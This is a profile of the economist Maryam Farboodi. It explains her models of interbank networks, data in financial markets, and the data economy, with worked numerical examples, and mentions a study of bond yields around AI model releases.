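# Maryam Farboodi: career and research in finance and the economics of data

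## Career from Chicago to MIT, and research on networks of banks

Maryam Farboodi is an economic theorist who studies finance and the economics of data. She joined the MIT Sloan School of Management in 2018, and a paper of hers dated July 2026 lists her affiliation as Cornell University. Debates about AI and growth depend partly on questions that financial economists already had tools to study, such as the value of a better forecast and who ends up holding the data behind it. Farboodi has modeled an economy in which firms accumulate data, and in 2026 she modeled automation by AI. She has also looked in bond prices for signs of what investors expect from AI.

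### Education and posts

Farboodi earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from Sharif University of Technology in Iran (2004), a master's in computer science from the University of Maryland at College Park (2006) and a master's in economics from the University of Texas at Austin (2008), according to her January 2023 CV on the MIT Sloan website. From 2009 to 2014 she did a PhD in financial economics at the University of Chicago, in a joint program of the Booth School of Business and the economics department. She then spent a year as a postdoctoral fellow at Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance and three more as an assistant professor before moving to MIT. Since 2019 she has also been affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research network, and its European counterpart, the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR).

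Her current rank is less clear. In the spring of 2026, her MIT Sloan profile, *Maryam Farboodi*, listed her as the Jon D. Gruber Career Development Associate Professor of Finance, while the MIT Sloan finance group's list, *Faculty Leading Excellence in Finance*, gave only "Associate Professor". The July 2026 paper lists her affiliations as Cornell, NBER and CEPR, without a title. Her CV gives her NBER post as "Faculty Research Fellow", and her MIT profile gives it as "Research Fellow".

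Farboodi received two honors in 2024, the Elaine Bennett Research Prize and a Sloan Research Fellowship for 2024 to 2026. The Bennett Prize goes each year to a woman economist no more than about ten years past her PhD, for outstanding research in any field of economics. In its announcement, *Maryam Farboodi Receives the 2024 Elaine Bennett Research Prize*, the American Economic Association credited her work on big data in finance, much of it with Laura Veldkamp of Columbia University, and her papers on financial networks and credit cycles. The Sloan fellowship is for early-career researchers. In Chicago Booth's *A Rising Academic Star Tackles Big Data*, Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, praised "her willingness to tackle difficult problems, often giving them a new twist", and called her an important contributor to network theory. Rajan worked with her at Chicago,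 so he is not a neutral source. In the same article, Farboodi describes much of her work as applied theory, which means building mathematical models of a specific economic phenomenon and sometimes fitting them to data. A project usually takes her four to five years.

Farboodi's most direct contribution to the argument over AI and growth is the paper with the Cornell affiliation, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025). It tracked US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines clustered around releases after which forecasters on the site Metaculus predicted an earlier date for general AI. This is puzzling because people who expect to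 be much richer should save less, which should raise interest rates. Taken at face value, the simplest model implies that an average release either lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or cut the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, whether catastrophe or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. It is also possible that the gains from AI may go to wealthy households that save heavily and buy bonds, or that AI may make the government's debt look safer. Andrews and Farboodi say their data cannot distinguish among these explanations, so the evidence that investors react to AI news is much stronger than the evidence for any account of what they believe.

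### Information, precision and non-rivalry

Most of her research on data uses a narrow, measurable idea of information: a signal, such as a sales record or an earnings report, that makes a forecast less wrong on average. Economists measure it by precision, which is one divided by the variance of the forecast error. For the usual bell-shaped errors the arithmetic is simple:

- A forecast with an error variance of 4 has a precision of 1/4 = 0.25.
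- Add an independent signal of precision 0.25 and the total is 0.5, so the variance falls to 2.

Data is also non-rival, meaning many can use it at once without using it up. If ten firms hold copies of that signal, each gains the full 0.25, whereas ten firms sharing a ton of steel get a tenth of a ton each.

### Why banks choose risky links

In her best-known work on banks, *Intermediation and Voluntary Exposure to Counterparty Risk*, Farboodi (2021) studies why banks form links with one another at all. Many economists blamed the severity of the 2008 crisis on excessive links between financial firms, but most models took those links as given and traced how a failure spreads along them. In Farboodi's model, banks choose their links. The model leaves out problems of information, so every bank knows who can invest, who has promised to lend to whom and how each project turned out. An early version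 of the paper won a finance theory award in 2014, the year of her PhD, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published the article in 2023.

There are two kinds of bank in the model. Funding banks raise money from households but never have anything to invest in. Project banks raise nothing from households, and each has some chance of finding a risky investment. (Farboodi labels them NI and I.) Events run over three dates:

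1. Before anyone knows where the investments will turn up, banks agree who will lend to whom.
2. Investments appear at some of the project banks, and money flows to them, but only along the links already in place.
3. Each investment pays off or fails. A bank that cannot repay its debts defaults and loses the value of its other business.

Because the links come first, money often has to pass through a bank between two parties that do not deal directly, which is called intermediation. The intermediary keeps a share of the gain and takes on counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of a contract fails to pay. If the investment fails, the investing bank cannot repay the intermediary, which cannot repay its own lender, and all of them default.

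The banks split the expected surplus by a fixed formula, the α-rule. The bank that invests keeps a fraction 1 − α of it. The bank that lent to the investing bank keeps the same fraction of what is left, and so on back along the chain to the original lender, which gets the remainder.

Suppose that α is one half and that each funding bank raises $100 million. An investment of $100 million returns $150 million with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, so its expected surplus is 0.8 × 150 − 100 = $20 million. With a direct loan, the borrower and lender expect $10 million each. With a bank in between, the investing bank still expects $10 million, while the intermediary and the original lender expect $5 million each. To produce this split, the investing bank owes the intermediary $137.5 million, and the intermediary owes the original lender $131.25 million. The intermediary keeps the $6.25 million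 difference if the investment succeeds. If a default destroys $10 million of a bank's other business, each bank in the chain expects to lose 0.2 × 10 = $2 million, which leaves the intermediary with an expected net gain of $3 million.

Now take four banks. A and B are project banks, each with an even chance of an investment, and C and D are funding banks. In one possible network C acts as a hub: D lends to C, and C lends to whichever project bank has an investment. In the other, C lends to A, D lends to B, and A and B lend to each other. When A and B both have investments, the hub puts all the money into one of them at random (Farboodi rules out spreading it, to keep diversification out of the argument), while in the second network each invests what it has borrowed from its own funding bank. Averaging over all the cases gives these expected profits, net of the cost of default, in millions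 of dollars:

| Bank | C as hub | A and B linked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (project) | 6.75 | 7.25 | +0.50 |
| B (project) | 6.75 | 7.25 | +0.50 |
| C (funding) | 9.75 | 4.75 | −5.00 |
| D (funding) | 2.25 | 4.75 | +2.50 |
| All four | 25.50 | 24.00 | −1.50 |

A, B and D all gain by abandoning the hub, and they do not need C's consent. D no longer has to pay C for every loan. A and B become exposed to each other's failures, but the spread more than compensates them. The hub therefore fails Farboodi's test for a lasting network, group stability, which requires that no group of banks can rearrange its links so that every member is strictly better off. Yet the four banks together are $1.5 million worse off after the change. Whenever there is something to invest in, the same $200 million goes into projects in both networks, so the spread only moves money from one bank to another. The banks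 lose overall because four of them stand to fail instead of three, and default destroys real value.

The outcome depends on the ratio of the intermediary's expected spread to its expected cost of default, here 5 / 2 = 2.5. With four banks, the hub breaks up once this ratio exceeds 1 + q / (2(1 − q)), where q is the chance that a project bank finds an investment. At q = 0.5 the threshold is 1.5. If default cost a project bank $20 million instead of $10 million, the ratio would drop to 1.25, and A and B would not want to leave the hub. But if A and B were already linked, they could stay linked, because neither funding bank would agree to take D's old position of always lending through another bank. At ratios below one half, banks may instead refuse to intermediate, leaving good investments short of money.

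With many banks, the same forces produce a core-periphery network, where a few densely linked banks connect many sparsely linked ones. Funding banks want the shortest route to an investment, so they lend to a project bank that is linked to all the others. Project banks with enough of these lenders can honor promises to every other project bank, and they form the core. Farboodi proves that when spreads are high enough relative to default costs and there are enough funding banks, every stable network has this shape, and every network of this shape is inefficient. The best network also has a bank at the center, but it is a funding bank, whose money would be at risk anyway.

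### How the result depends on its assumptions

Farboodi imposes the α-rule in the main model rather than deriving it, then shows that the results hold under a wider class of rules. These rules must give every bank on a chain a positive share of the surplus, and the share can depend only on the chain and the bank's position in it. Removing an intermediary must leave no one else with less and the original lender with strictly more. An appendix derives the α-rule from the plausible friction that a borrower can divert a fraction 1 − α of any loan. In another variation, banks first receive compensation for their default costs, and project banks still move into the core if investments are profitable enough. If competition drove the intermediary's share to zero, though, A and B would have no reason to take on each other's risk.

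In the example, C loses $5 million when the hub breaks up and the other three gain only $3.5 million between them, so C could in principle pay them to stay. Farboodi excludes such side payments, arguing that no spare money is available when the loans are made and that a borrower cannot commit to paying more later than the debt contract says. That is reasonable for a single loan, but less obviously so for banks that deal with each other for years and can return a favor elsewhere. In the slides for a conference talk, *Intermediation and Voluntary Exposure to Counterparty Risk*, Farboodi (2015) listed partial renegotiation and side payments among the changes under which the result still holds, provided that competition among banks stays incomplete.

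The links also have to be hard to change. If a bank with money could freely open a new link once it saw where the investments were, it would lend directly and the core would have no purpose. She can point to data from the American market for overnight loans between banks, where about 60 percent of what a bank borrows in a month comes from the same lender. Letting banks spread their loans weakens the conclusion more than the other changes do. A core of project banks still forms, but she can show that it is wasteful only for some parameter values.

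Studies of interbank and derivatives markets in several countries find a small core, and dealers in the core of the corporate bond market charge peripheral dealers more than they charge each other, as the model implies. This supports her account of how links form, but it is little help in judging waste, since nobody observes the efficient network needed for comparison. In the slides, the two project banks in the four-bank case are called Wachovia and Lehman. Farboodi's reading of 2008 is that large institutions knowingly took on the risk of a rare disaster to earn the spread, rather than overlooking it. The model shows that such behavior could be rational even if banks expected no bailout, but it cannot establish whether this motivated the banks in 2008.

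Bailouts make matters worse by changing the network itself, an effect that the usual estimates of their cost leave out. When default costs a project bank $20 million, the hub can survive. If the government promises to cover half the loss, A and B again face a cost of $10 million, the ratio returns to 2.5, and the hub breaks up, although a failure destroys as much as it did before. Farboodi also argues against a cap on the number of a bank's counterparties, which US regulators considered and dropped when they wrote the rules under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A cap would rule out the efficient hub and push the system toward a larger core. Her model supports a central clearing party, a non-investing institution through which all lending must pass. When spreads are high, the authorities would have to impose this arrangement because banks would not keep to it voluntarily.

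### Markets in which a core is useful

*The Emergence of Market Structure* (Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer, 2022) gives a reason for caution about treating a dense core as a sign of trouble. It models an over-the-counter market, where traders meet in pairs instead of on an exchange, and all traders start out alike. Each pays for a contact rate, the speed at which she meets others. From time to time a trader's taste changes, so that she holds an asset she no longer wants or lacks one she now wants. If everyone chose the same contact rate, a trader who picked a slightly higher one could profit by taking unwanted positions off the others and passing them on quickly. A trader who picked a slightly lower one could spend less on contacts and rely on the others to do this for her. Both choices are better than choosing the common rate, so traders who start out identical end up with different contact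 rates.

When each contact costs the same, the resulting distribution of contact rates has a long tail. Among very active traders, the share with a contact rate above a given level falls by about three quarters when that level doubles. The middlemen at the far end are a vanishingly small group but take part in a positive fraction of all trades. Real markets look roughly similar. Studies that Farboodi and colleagues cite put 2.7 percent of German banks and 13 percent of Dutch banks in the core of their interbank markets, and the top 50 dealers account for 80 percent of transactions in the corporate bond market. Even as the cost of a contact approaches zero, assets still travel through chains of intermediaries, so trading volume settles at nearly five times what it would be if buyers and sellers found each other directly.

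The market in this model is also inefficient, but for a different reason. Traders buy too many contacts because each ignores the meetings she diverts from others, and the best policy taxes frequent traders more per trade than occasional ones. A planner seeking the best outcome would still keep the middlemen and rely on them more than the market does. The model leaves out default, which causes all the harm in the paper on banks. Farboodi and her coauthors also prove that any distribution of contact rates can satisfy the conditions for an optimum under some cost of making contacts. A regulator who sees a few firms at the center of a market therefore cannot tell from the network's shape alone whether there is a problem. The regulator also needs to know what the links cost and what happens when one of the firms fails.

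### Credit cycles and decentralized finance

With Péter Kondor, Farboodi has studied how lenders' standards move with the economy. Their 2023 paper in the *Journal of Financial Economics* shows how credit markets and the quality of production can drive each other through repeated cycles of loose and tight lending. According to the American Economic Association's summary, tight credit sometimes has a cleansing effect in these cycles. "Heterogeneous Global Booms and Busts", published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022, extends the idea to multiple countries to explain why they fare so differently in the same global cycle.

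Farboodi returned to the subject of financial intermediaries in "Information and Market Power in DeFi Intermediation", a May 2024 working paper with Pablo Azar and Adrian Casillas. The paper deals with intermediaries in decentralized finance (DeFi), which consists of financial applications that run on blockchains, and with the market power these intermediaries may hold.

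## Data in financial markets and the work with Laura Veldkamp

In Farboodi's model of bank networks, every bank knows everything that matters, but in her papers with Laura Veldkamp, investors do not know what a share will pay and decide which data to process before they buy. Veldkamp, now at Columbia Business School, was at New York University when they began and had already written a book on information choice in macroeconomics and finance. Their first joint working paper, *Long Run Growth of Financial Technology* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2017), came out in May 2017. Their first joint journal article followed in August 2018, according to Farboodi's CV on the MIT Sloan website. In a later review of the field, *Data and Markets* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2023), they argued that the largest American firms owe most of their market value to data, which research in macroeconomics and finance has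 largely ignored.

Their finance papers build on a standard model called noisy rational expectations, in which investors trade on private signals and share prices reflect what they know. Other people trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, and because of these noise trades, no one can infer the investors' information exactly from the price.

### Cheaper capital for large firms

The share of the US workforce at firms with more than 1,000 employees rose from about a quarter in the 1980s to about a third by the late 2010s. Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp asked whether investors' growing ability to process data had helped these firms expand in *Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms* (2018). Large firms have long raised money more cheaply than small ones, partly because their earnings are steadier. But the gap in volatility between the two groups showed no lasting trend,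 so it could not explain a widening gap in the cost of capital. A growing difference in how much investors knew about each group might explain it instead.

In the model, investors pay less for a share than they expect it to return, as compensation for risk. Leaving interest aside, this discount, which is the firm's cost of capital per share, equals ρ × V × x, where ρ is investors' aversion to risk, V is the variance of the average investor's forecast error and x is the number of shares. If new data doubles the precision of the forecast, V halves and so does the discount. Investors' total processing capacity limits how much they can learn, and so does the amount of data about each firm, which grows with the firm's past size. More computing power therefore helps little with a small firm that has almost no record to study. The model treats small firms and young firms as the same.

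Begenau and her coauthors simulated two firms, one initially five times as large as the other, with processing capacity growing by 36.8 percent a year from 1980, in line with processor speeds. The large firm's cost of capital fell from about 50 percent of expected earnings per share to nearly 1 percent. The small firm's cost of capital did not fall in this way until the firm had grown enough to generate more data. Over their first five years, a large firm that entered in 1980 grew by 39.5 percent a year and a small one by 7.3 percent. Among firms that entered in 2000, when capacity was 527 times its 1980 level, the large firm grew by 59.9 percent a year and the small one still by 7.3 percent. When they froze capacity at its 1985 level, or removed the limit on data about small firms, the two firms converged in size.

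These simulated gaps are much larger than the real ones. Among listed American firms, the assets of the largest quarter grew 2.1 percentage points a year faster than those of the smaller half before 1980, and 8.2 points faster between 1980 and 2007. The widening gap is consistent with the simulation, but many other things changed over those decades. Begenau and colleagues also chose a limit on data that would constrain only the small firm, for about the first decade, and say the two firms would otherwise differ little. Firms in their model raise money only by selling shares, although venture capital and retained profits would soften the effect. Begenau and colleagues claim only that the mechanism could matter, and the simulation supports that. It does not give a usable estimate of how much of the shift toward large firms came from data.

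### Studying firms or studying other traders

More processing power may also change the kind of data investors want. In *Long Run Growth of Financial Data Technology* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2019), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2020, investors choose between fundamental data and order-flow data, which the paper calls demand data. Fundamental data helps predict a firm's dividends, while demand data helps identify noise trades. A common worry is that traders who mine other people's orders rely on those people's research and stop doing their own, which makes prices less informative about firms.

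Suppose the share price moves by C for each unit of news about the next dividend and by D for each unit of noise trading. The ratio C/D then measures how clear a signal the price is. An investor picks the precision of her fundamental data, Ω_f, and of her order-flow data, Ω_x, to solve

maximize Ω_f + (C/D)² Ω_x, subject to Ω_f² + χΩ_x² ≤ K.

K is her processing capacity, and χ measures how much of it order-flow data uses relative to dividend data. Because the constraint squares each precision, each additional unit of precision about the same thing uses more capacity than the last, so she does better to study both. In the objective, (C/D)² is the rate at which knowledge of noise trades turns into knowledge of dividends. The best choice is Ω_x = (C/D)² Ω_f / χ.

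The table shows this calculation for χ = 1. The values of K and C/D are invented for illustration; in the full model, C/D depends on all the investors' choices.

| K | (C/D)² | Fundamental, Ω_f | Order flow, Ω_x | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.29 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 8 | 6 | 12.5 |
| 169 | 2.40 | 5 | 12 | 33.8 |

When investors know little, the price contains hardly any information, so there is no point in removing the noise from it. As they learn more, an investor who can spot the noise trades can infer from the price what others have discovered. She can also profit by selling when uninformed buyers have pushed the price too high. Her trades make the price more informative, which makes order-flow data more valuable to the next investor. Between the second and third rows, fundamental research falls from 8 to 5, yet each investor ends up knowing far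 more about dividends. Farboodi and Veldkamp therefore answer the worry about free riding by arguing that the price becomes more informative because the average trader is better informed, even though fewer resources go into original research.

Investors do not end up using only order-flow data, because shares are long-lived. Today's buyer will have to resell later, and the more data future investors process, the more strongly the resale price will react to news that nobody can know yet. Data therefore removes some risk today but creates risk for anyone who plans to resell. In the long run, these effects balance and the two kinds of data grow in proportion.

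The same resale risk weakens a popular defense of algorithmic trading. Firms that take the other side of uninformed orders say they provide liquidity, meaning that a sale moves the price less. Farboodi and Veldkamp fitted the model to S&P 500 firms from 1985 to 2015, with data processing growing by 20 percent a year. In the fitted model, an uninformed trade of 1 percent of a firm's shares moved the price by 0.6 to 0.7 percent, and this effect barely changed as technology improved.

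Their evidence for the shift in strategies is thin. Hedge funds that describe their approach as fundamental have managed less and less money since 2000, while other strategies have grown. Google searches for "order flow" roughly tripled between 2004 and 2016 and searches for "fundamental analysis" fell by about half, but searches are weak evidence of what professional traders do. The authors call the evidence suggestive and do not claim that their model is the main explanation.

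It is also unclear what the rest of the economy gains. Dividends in the model are fixed in advance, so data only moves money from one trader to another. The best outcome would be for nobody to have any data, because investors with the same beliefs would share risk fully. In an appendix, Farboodi and Veldkamp sketch two ways production could benefit. A more informative share price makes stock a better incentive for managers, and a more liquid market lets a firm raise more money for investment. Both links are plausible, but Farboodi and Veldkamp assume them and do not estimate their size.

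### Measuring what investors know

Economists usually measure price informativeness by how well share prices predict later earnings. In support of their model, Farboodi and Veldkamp cite a study by Bai, Philippon and Savov, which found that this measure rose 60 percent at a three-year horizon between 1960 and 2010. But the measure can change even when investors' knowledge stays the same. For instance, the same earnings news moves the price of a fast-growing firm more because it implies larger profits for years to come.

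Farboodi, Matray and colleagues (2022), in *Where Has All the Data Gone?*, tried to isolate the part that comes from data. They used American listed firms outside finance from 1962 to 2016 and removed movements in prices and earnings that firms shared with the market. They separated the 500 largest firms by market value from the rest, then picked out high-growth and low-growth firms in each group by comparing book value with market value. For each of the resulting four groups, in each decade, they regressed earnings three years ahead on current market value, with both divided by the firm's assets and with controls for past earnings and industry. Multiplying the coefficient by the standard deviation of the market-value ratio gives price informativeness. Their model breaks this into three parts:

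informativeness = volatility × growth × data.

The first part compares the variability of earnings with that of prices, and the second reflects how strongly growth magnifies earnings news. The data part is the share of uncertainty about a firm's own earnings that the average investor's information removes. If information cuts the variance of the forecast error from 4 to 2, the data part is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The authors can estimate everything else in the equation, so they get the data part by division.

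For large high-growth firms, informativeness rose from 0.015 in the 1960s to 0.023 in the 2010s. The growth part fell from 25.87 to 6.69 over the same period, which on its own would have cut informativeness by about three quarters. A small rise in the volatility part was not enough to make up for this, so investors must have known more. The estimates of the data part are:

| Decade | Large, high growth | Small, high growth | Large, low growth | Small, low growth |
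|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1970s | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 1980s | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 1990s | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2000s | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 2010s | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Only the large high-growth firms show a sustained rise. Wall Street analysts also shifted their coverage toward high-growth firms in the 2000s and 2010s, especially among large firms. But the individual estimates are shaky. It is hard to believe that investors knew most of what there was to know about small high-growth firms in the 1960s and almost nothing a decade later. The value of 0.95 is also the cap the authors applied to estimates above 1, which the model does not allow. The trend for large high-growth firms differs significantly from the trends for both low-growth groups, but not from the trend for small high-growth firms. There is therefore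 better evidence that investors favored large high-growth firms over low-growth firms than over small high-growth firms.

Farboodi and colleagues also estimated how precise a signal the price alone gives about a firm's own earnings. They found a decline in all four groups, because noise in prices grew faster than the information in them. The 2020 model, which holds the amount of noise trading constant, predicts a rise. Precision does rise when the researchers leave market-wide movements in the data, so prices may have become more informative about the economy as a whole but less informative about individual firms. The sample ends in 2016, before language models made it practical to read the filings of thousands of small companies, so it cannot show whether the gap has since narrowed.

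To explain the divergence, the authors calculate what the first unit of precision about each kind of firm would be worth if nobody else had any data. This value rises roughly with the square of the firm's size, because investors can place larger bets on a larger firm, and growth magnifies the effect. Large firms grew much larger in the 1990s and 2000s, which made data about them more valuable. But by the same calculation, data on large low-growth firms was also valuable, and in one decade more valuable than data on large high-growth firms. Investors still seem to have learned little about the large low-growth firms. The authors suggest this is because research expertise takes time to build, but they do not test this explanation.

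Even a perfect measure of data would not show whether society benefits from the data. The paper cites a review in which Bond, Edmans and Goldstein concluded that more efficient markets do not always lead to more efficient use of resources.

### What a data stream is worth to an investor

The value of the first unit of precision is not a price that anyone would pay, since real investors already have data and compete with others who do. Farboodi, Singal and colleagues (2025), in *Valuing Financial Data*, offer a way to estimate what a particular investor should be willing to pay for a particular data stream:

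1. Regress past returns on the new data together with the data she already has, and record the forecast errors.
2. Repeat the regression without the new data.
3. Convert the difference in the errors into a gain in expected utility, given which assets she trades and how far her trades move prices.
4. Divide the gain by her absolute risk aversion, ρ, to get the riskless income that would be worth as much to her as the data.

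The investor does not need to know what other investors know. If they have already traded on a piece of information, the price reflects it and it no longer helps to predict returns, so its estimated value in the regressions is low.

The authors apply the method to analysts' earnings forecasts from 1985 to 2019. They consider two investors, one with $500,000 and one with $250 million, who can trade five portfolios of American shares. If their trades do not affect prices, both gain 0.082 units of utility from the forecasts. The authors set ρ to the natural logarithm of wealth divided by wealth. Dividing the utility gain by ρ gives a value of about $3,130 a year for the smaller investor and about $1.06 million for the larger one, some 340 times as much.

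Large trades move prices, though. With a realistic allowance for this, the values drop to about $2,000 and $129,000, because the richer investor moves prices against herself when she trades on what she has learned. An investor with $250 million would pay about $58,000 if she trades only growth stocks, about $11,000 if she trades only value stocks, and nothing if she trades only small stocks. The value also depends on the data she already has. The forecasts are worth $235,000 to the investor who trades all five portfolios if she has an index of market sentiment instead of the economic series assumed by default.

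When customers' valuations of data are far apart, a data seller who raised the price would lose few of them. Illiquid markets reduce the highest valuations most, which narrows the spread and makes customers more sensitive to price. Farboodi and colleagues add that a financial firm whose main asset is data could lose value when markets become illiquid, even if its data is as accurate as before.

The dollar figures are rough. The standard error on the $129,000 estimate is $66,000, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to nearly $260,000. The regressions also use all 35 years at once, so the estimated value of the data depends partly on patterns that an investor trading in 1990 could not yet have estimated. Few other estimates are available for comparison. Manela (2022), in conference slides also titled *Valuing Financial Data*, listed only four earlier empirical estimates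 of the value of financial information, three of them his own.

Farboodi told MIT Sloan that policy on data needs numbers of this kind. She next planned to study the value of a firm's data to society, which can differ from its value to the firm.

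## The model of the data economy

Investors usually have to buy their data, but most other firms accumulate it as they sell things and use it to run the business better. Since 2019, Farboodi and Veldkamp have been developing a model of an economy made up of such firms. They ask whether this economy could keep growing on data alone, and how much of its output official statistics miss.

### From a theory of growth to a tool for measurement

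The model sums up all of a firm's data in one number, the precision of its forecasts. This idea comes from *Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues, 2019), a five-equation sketch about the size of firms with different amounts of data. Farboodi and Veldkamp built a growth model around it in a June 2019 draft of *A Growth Model of the Data Economy* and concluded that without other improvements in technology, data-driven growth "will grind to a halt". In that draft, only one firm could use each piece of data.

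The NBER version of February 2021, *A Growth Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2021), made data non-rival and set out formal conditions for lasting growth. In this model, a firm that sells data keeps most of it, and might give up only 10 data points' worth of knowledge for every 100 it sells. If enough firms are unusually good at collecting data, those firms sell so much that they end up knowing less than the firms they sell to. They make large volumes of cheap, low-quality goods and earn most of their profit from data.

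By October 2021, Farboodi and Veldkamp had removed the word "growth" from the paper's title, making it *A Model of the Data Economy*. That version added an extension on research and claimed that firms produce an inefficient amount of data even when they use it only to improve their products (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2021). By July 2024, they had reversed this claim, dropped the result about data sellers and added an estimate of missing GDP (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2024). The latest version, dated June 23, 2026, still argues that data alone cannot sustain growth, but the abstract no longer mentions this (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026).

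The *Review of Economic Studies* has posted *A Model of the Data Economy* on its website without a volume or issue number, and the authors thank their editor and anonymous referees. The paper has therefore probably been through review but has not yet appeared in an issue.

### How a firm learns from its sales

Each firm has to choose a production technique without knowing which one is best. The technique can stand for anything a firm must guess, such as which color of car will sell or how much stock to hold. A period in the model runs as follows:

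1. The firm forecasts the best technique and adopts its forecast.
2. It rents an amount of capital k and makes k^α units of a good, where α is less than 1. The quality of the good falls with the squared gap between the chosen technique and the best one.
3. Production yields data in proportion to the number of units. Each data point is a noisy signal of the next period's best technique.
4. The firm can buy data or sell its own. A seller loses a fraction of what it sells, which can represent a lost competitive advantage, privacy rules or the cost of the transaction.

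The best technique has a lasting part, which drifts over time, and a temporary part that nobody can predict. Without the temporary part, a firm could use its own results to work out last period's best technique exactly, and all its older data would be worthless.

The stock of knowledge, Ω, is the precision of the firm's forecast of the lasting part. It changes according to

next Ω = 1 / (ρ²/Ω + σ²) + N/s².

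Here ρ is the persistence of the lasting part and σ² is the variance of the shocks to it. N is the number of new data points after any trade, and s² is the variance of the noise in each. The first term is the precision that remains from old knowledge. Predicting one period further ahead multiplies the error variance, 1/Ω, by ρ² and adds σ², and inverting the result gives this precision. The second term is the precision of the new data.

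Dividing the surviving knowledge by Ω gives the share that survives, so the depreciation rate is

1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω).

Firms also pay an adjustment cost when they change their stock of knowledge, because they need new computer systems and workers with different skills. Since Ω captures everything about a firm's data that matters for its future profits, Farboodi and Veldkamp can value data much as economists value machines, by how much one more unit would add to the firm's value.

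### Why abundant data loses value faster

Farboodi and Veldkamp quantify depreciation using ρ = 0.98 and σ² = 0.0026, which they estimate from US productivity data. The table applies these values to three illustrative stocks of knowledge. The last column uses their fitted estimate that quality equals a maximum of 1.18 minus 1.9 times the error variance.

| Stock of knowledge, Ω | Depreciation rate | Knowledge lost in a year | Quality lost to learnable errors |
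|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 4.1 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 18% | 18.1 | 0.019 |
| 200 | 32% | 64.9 | 0.0095 |

The more precisely a firm knows the position of a moving target, the more knowledge it loses when the target moves. Increasing the firm's stock of knowledge from 100 to 200 improves quality by 0.0095, half the gain from increasing it from 50 to 100, but more than triples the knowledge the firm must replace each year. The stock stops growing when new data only replaces what is lost.

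How quickly data loses its usefulness also depends on what the firm is forecasting. Data about where customers live stays useful longer than data about orders in the stock market, because the stock market changes faster.

### Slow starts, early losses and free apps

More data lets a firm make better goods, which gives it a reason to produce more, which generates more data. When data is scarce, this feedback loop can be stronger than diminishing returns, so a firm's growth speeds up as it learns. The loop can also trap a new firm that has little data, because it makes poor goods, so it produces few of them and gains little new data. In the model, a data-poor firm that enters a market of data-rich rivals grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

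This S-shaped path occurs only if returns to capital diminish enough, adjustment costs are low, and goods prices are high enough. With other parameter values, growth slows from the start. The path also depends on how much data other firms have. If every firm starts with little data, high-quality goods are scarce and their high price encourages production, but a firm that enters alone faces prices that its better-informed rivals have already driven down.

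Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that an entrant whose goods would have negative value without data must expect a loss in at least one period before it can expect a profit. It produces at a loss because the data it gains is an investment. Their example is Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion over its first 17 quarters as a public company. Amazon was also building warehouses and cutting prices to attract customers, so its losses are consistent with the model but weak evidence that data was the reason.

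A firm's accounts include data it has bought but not data it has generated. In a simulation of a young firm, the share of market value missing from the accounts for this reason rises from 15 to 30 percent. The authors find it reassuring that Crouzet and Eberly estimated a similar rise in the share of all intangible assets, from 17 percent in the late 1980s to 29 percent in 2015. The similarity could easily be a coincidence, because the simulation follows one firm as it ages, while the estimate follows many firms over decades and covers much besides data.

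If data is valuable enough, a firm will produce goods even at a price of zero. This is the model's explanation for free apps, whose users provide data instead of money. Farboodi and Veldkamp call this data barter, and argue that ordinary sales are partly barter too. For example, suppose a good costs a store $20 to supply and the data from the sale is worth $2. Competition would push the price down to $18, and GDP would count the sale as $18.

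### Why data alone cannot sustain growth

In the long run, diminishing returns win, because a forecast error cannot fall below zero. Copying data does not help, since it makes data more abundant without changing this limit. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that growth could continue forever on data alone only if both of these conditions held:

- Perfect forecasts would allow infinite output.
- Nothing that affects productivity would be truly random, so firms could predict it perfectly from data available one period earlier.

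Farboodi and Veldkamp find both conditions implausible. A society that knew tomorrow's conditions could at best produce today what it would otherwise have produced tomorrow, a finite amount. And if some events are random, forecast errors never reach zero. In the 2021 NBER version, they granted that the first condition is "perhaps obvious" as mathematics. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that data does nothing except improve forecasts, so how widely it applies depends on how much of the world's data fits that description.

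Data used for research may be able to sustain growth. In an extension of the model, better forecasts make each improvement in quality larger, and improvements are permanent. A firm with a constant stock of knowledge can then raise quality by the same amount every period, whereas in the main model its quality would stay constant. The extension assumes that records of who bought what are useful for discovering new technology. The authors conclude that statisticians should measure research data separately. The 2021 version raised the possibility that research depends instead on data that laboratories produce with their own labor and equipment, in which case customer data would do no more for growth than it does in the main model. None of these versions covers data that trains AI to do people's work, which Farboodi models separately.

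Other economists put data directly into the production function, so that more data raises productivity without having to improve forecasts. Farboodi and Veldkamp cite Jones and Tonetti, and Cong and colleagues, who use this approach to study the tension between growth and privacy. In 2021, Farboodi and Veldkamp said that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions about privacy may still hold when data is treated as information, but that long-run growth gives way to stagnation. However, in the 2026 version, they accept that the direct approach may be a useful shorthand for data used in research. *Data and the Aggregate Economy*, a review of the field by Veldkamp and Chung, also discusses innovation and the improvement of business processes as different applications of data. A retailer predicting demand for umbrellas soon runs out of errors to remove, whereas a drug company looking for new molecules may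 not.

### Efficiency and data that hurts rivals

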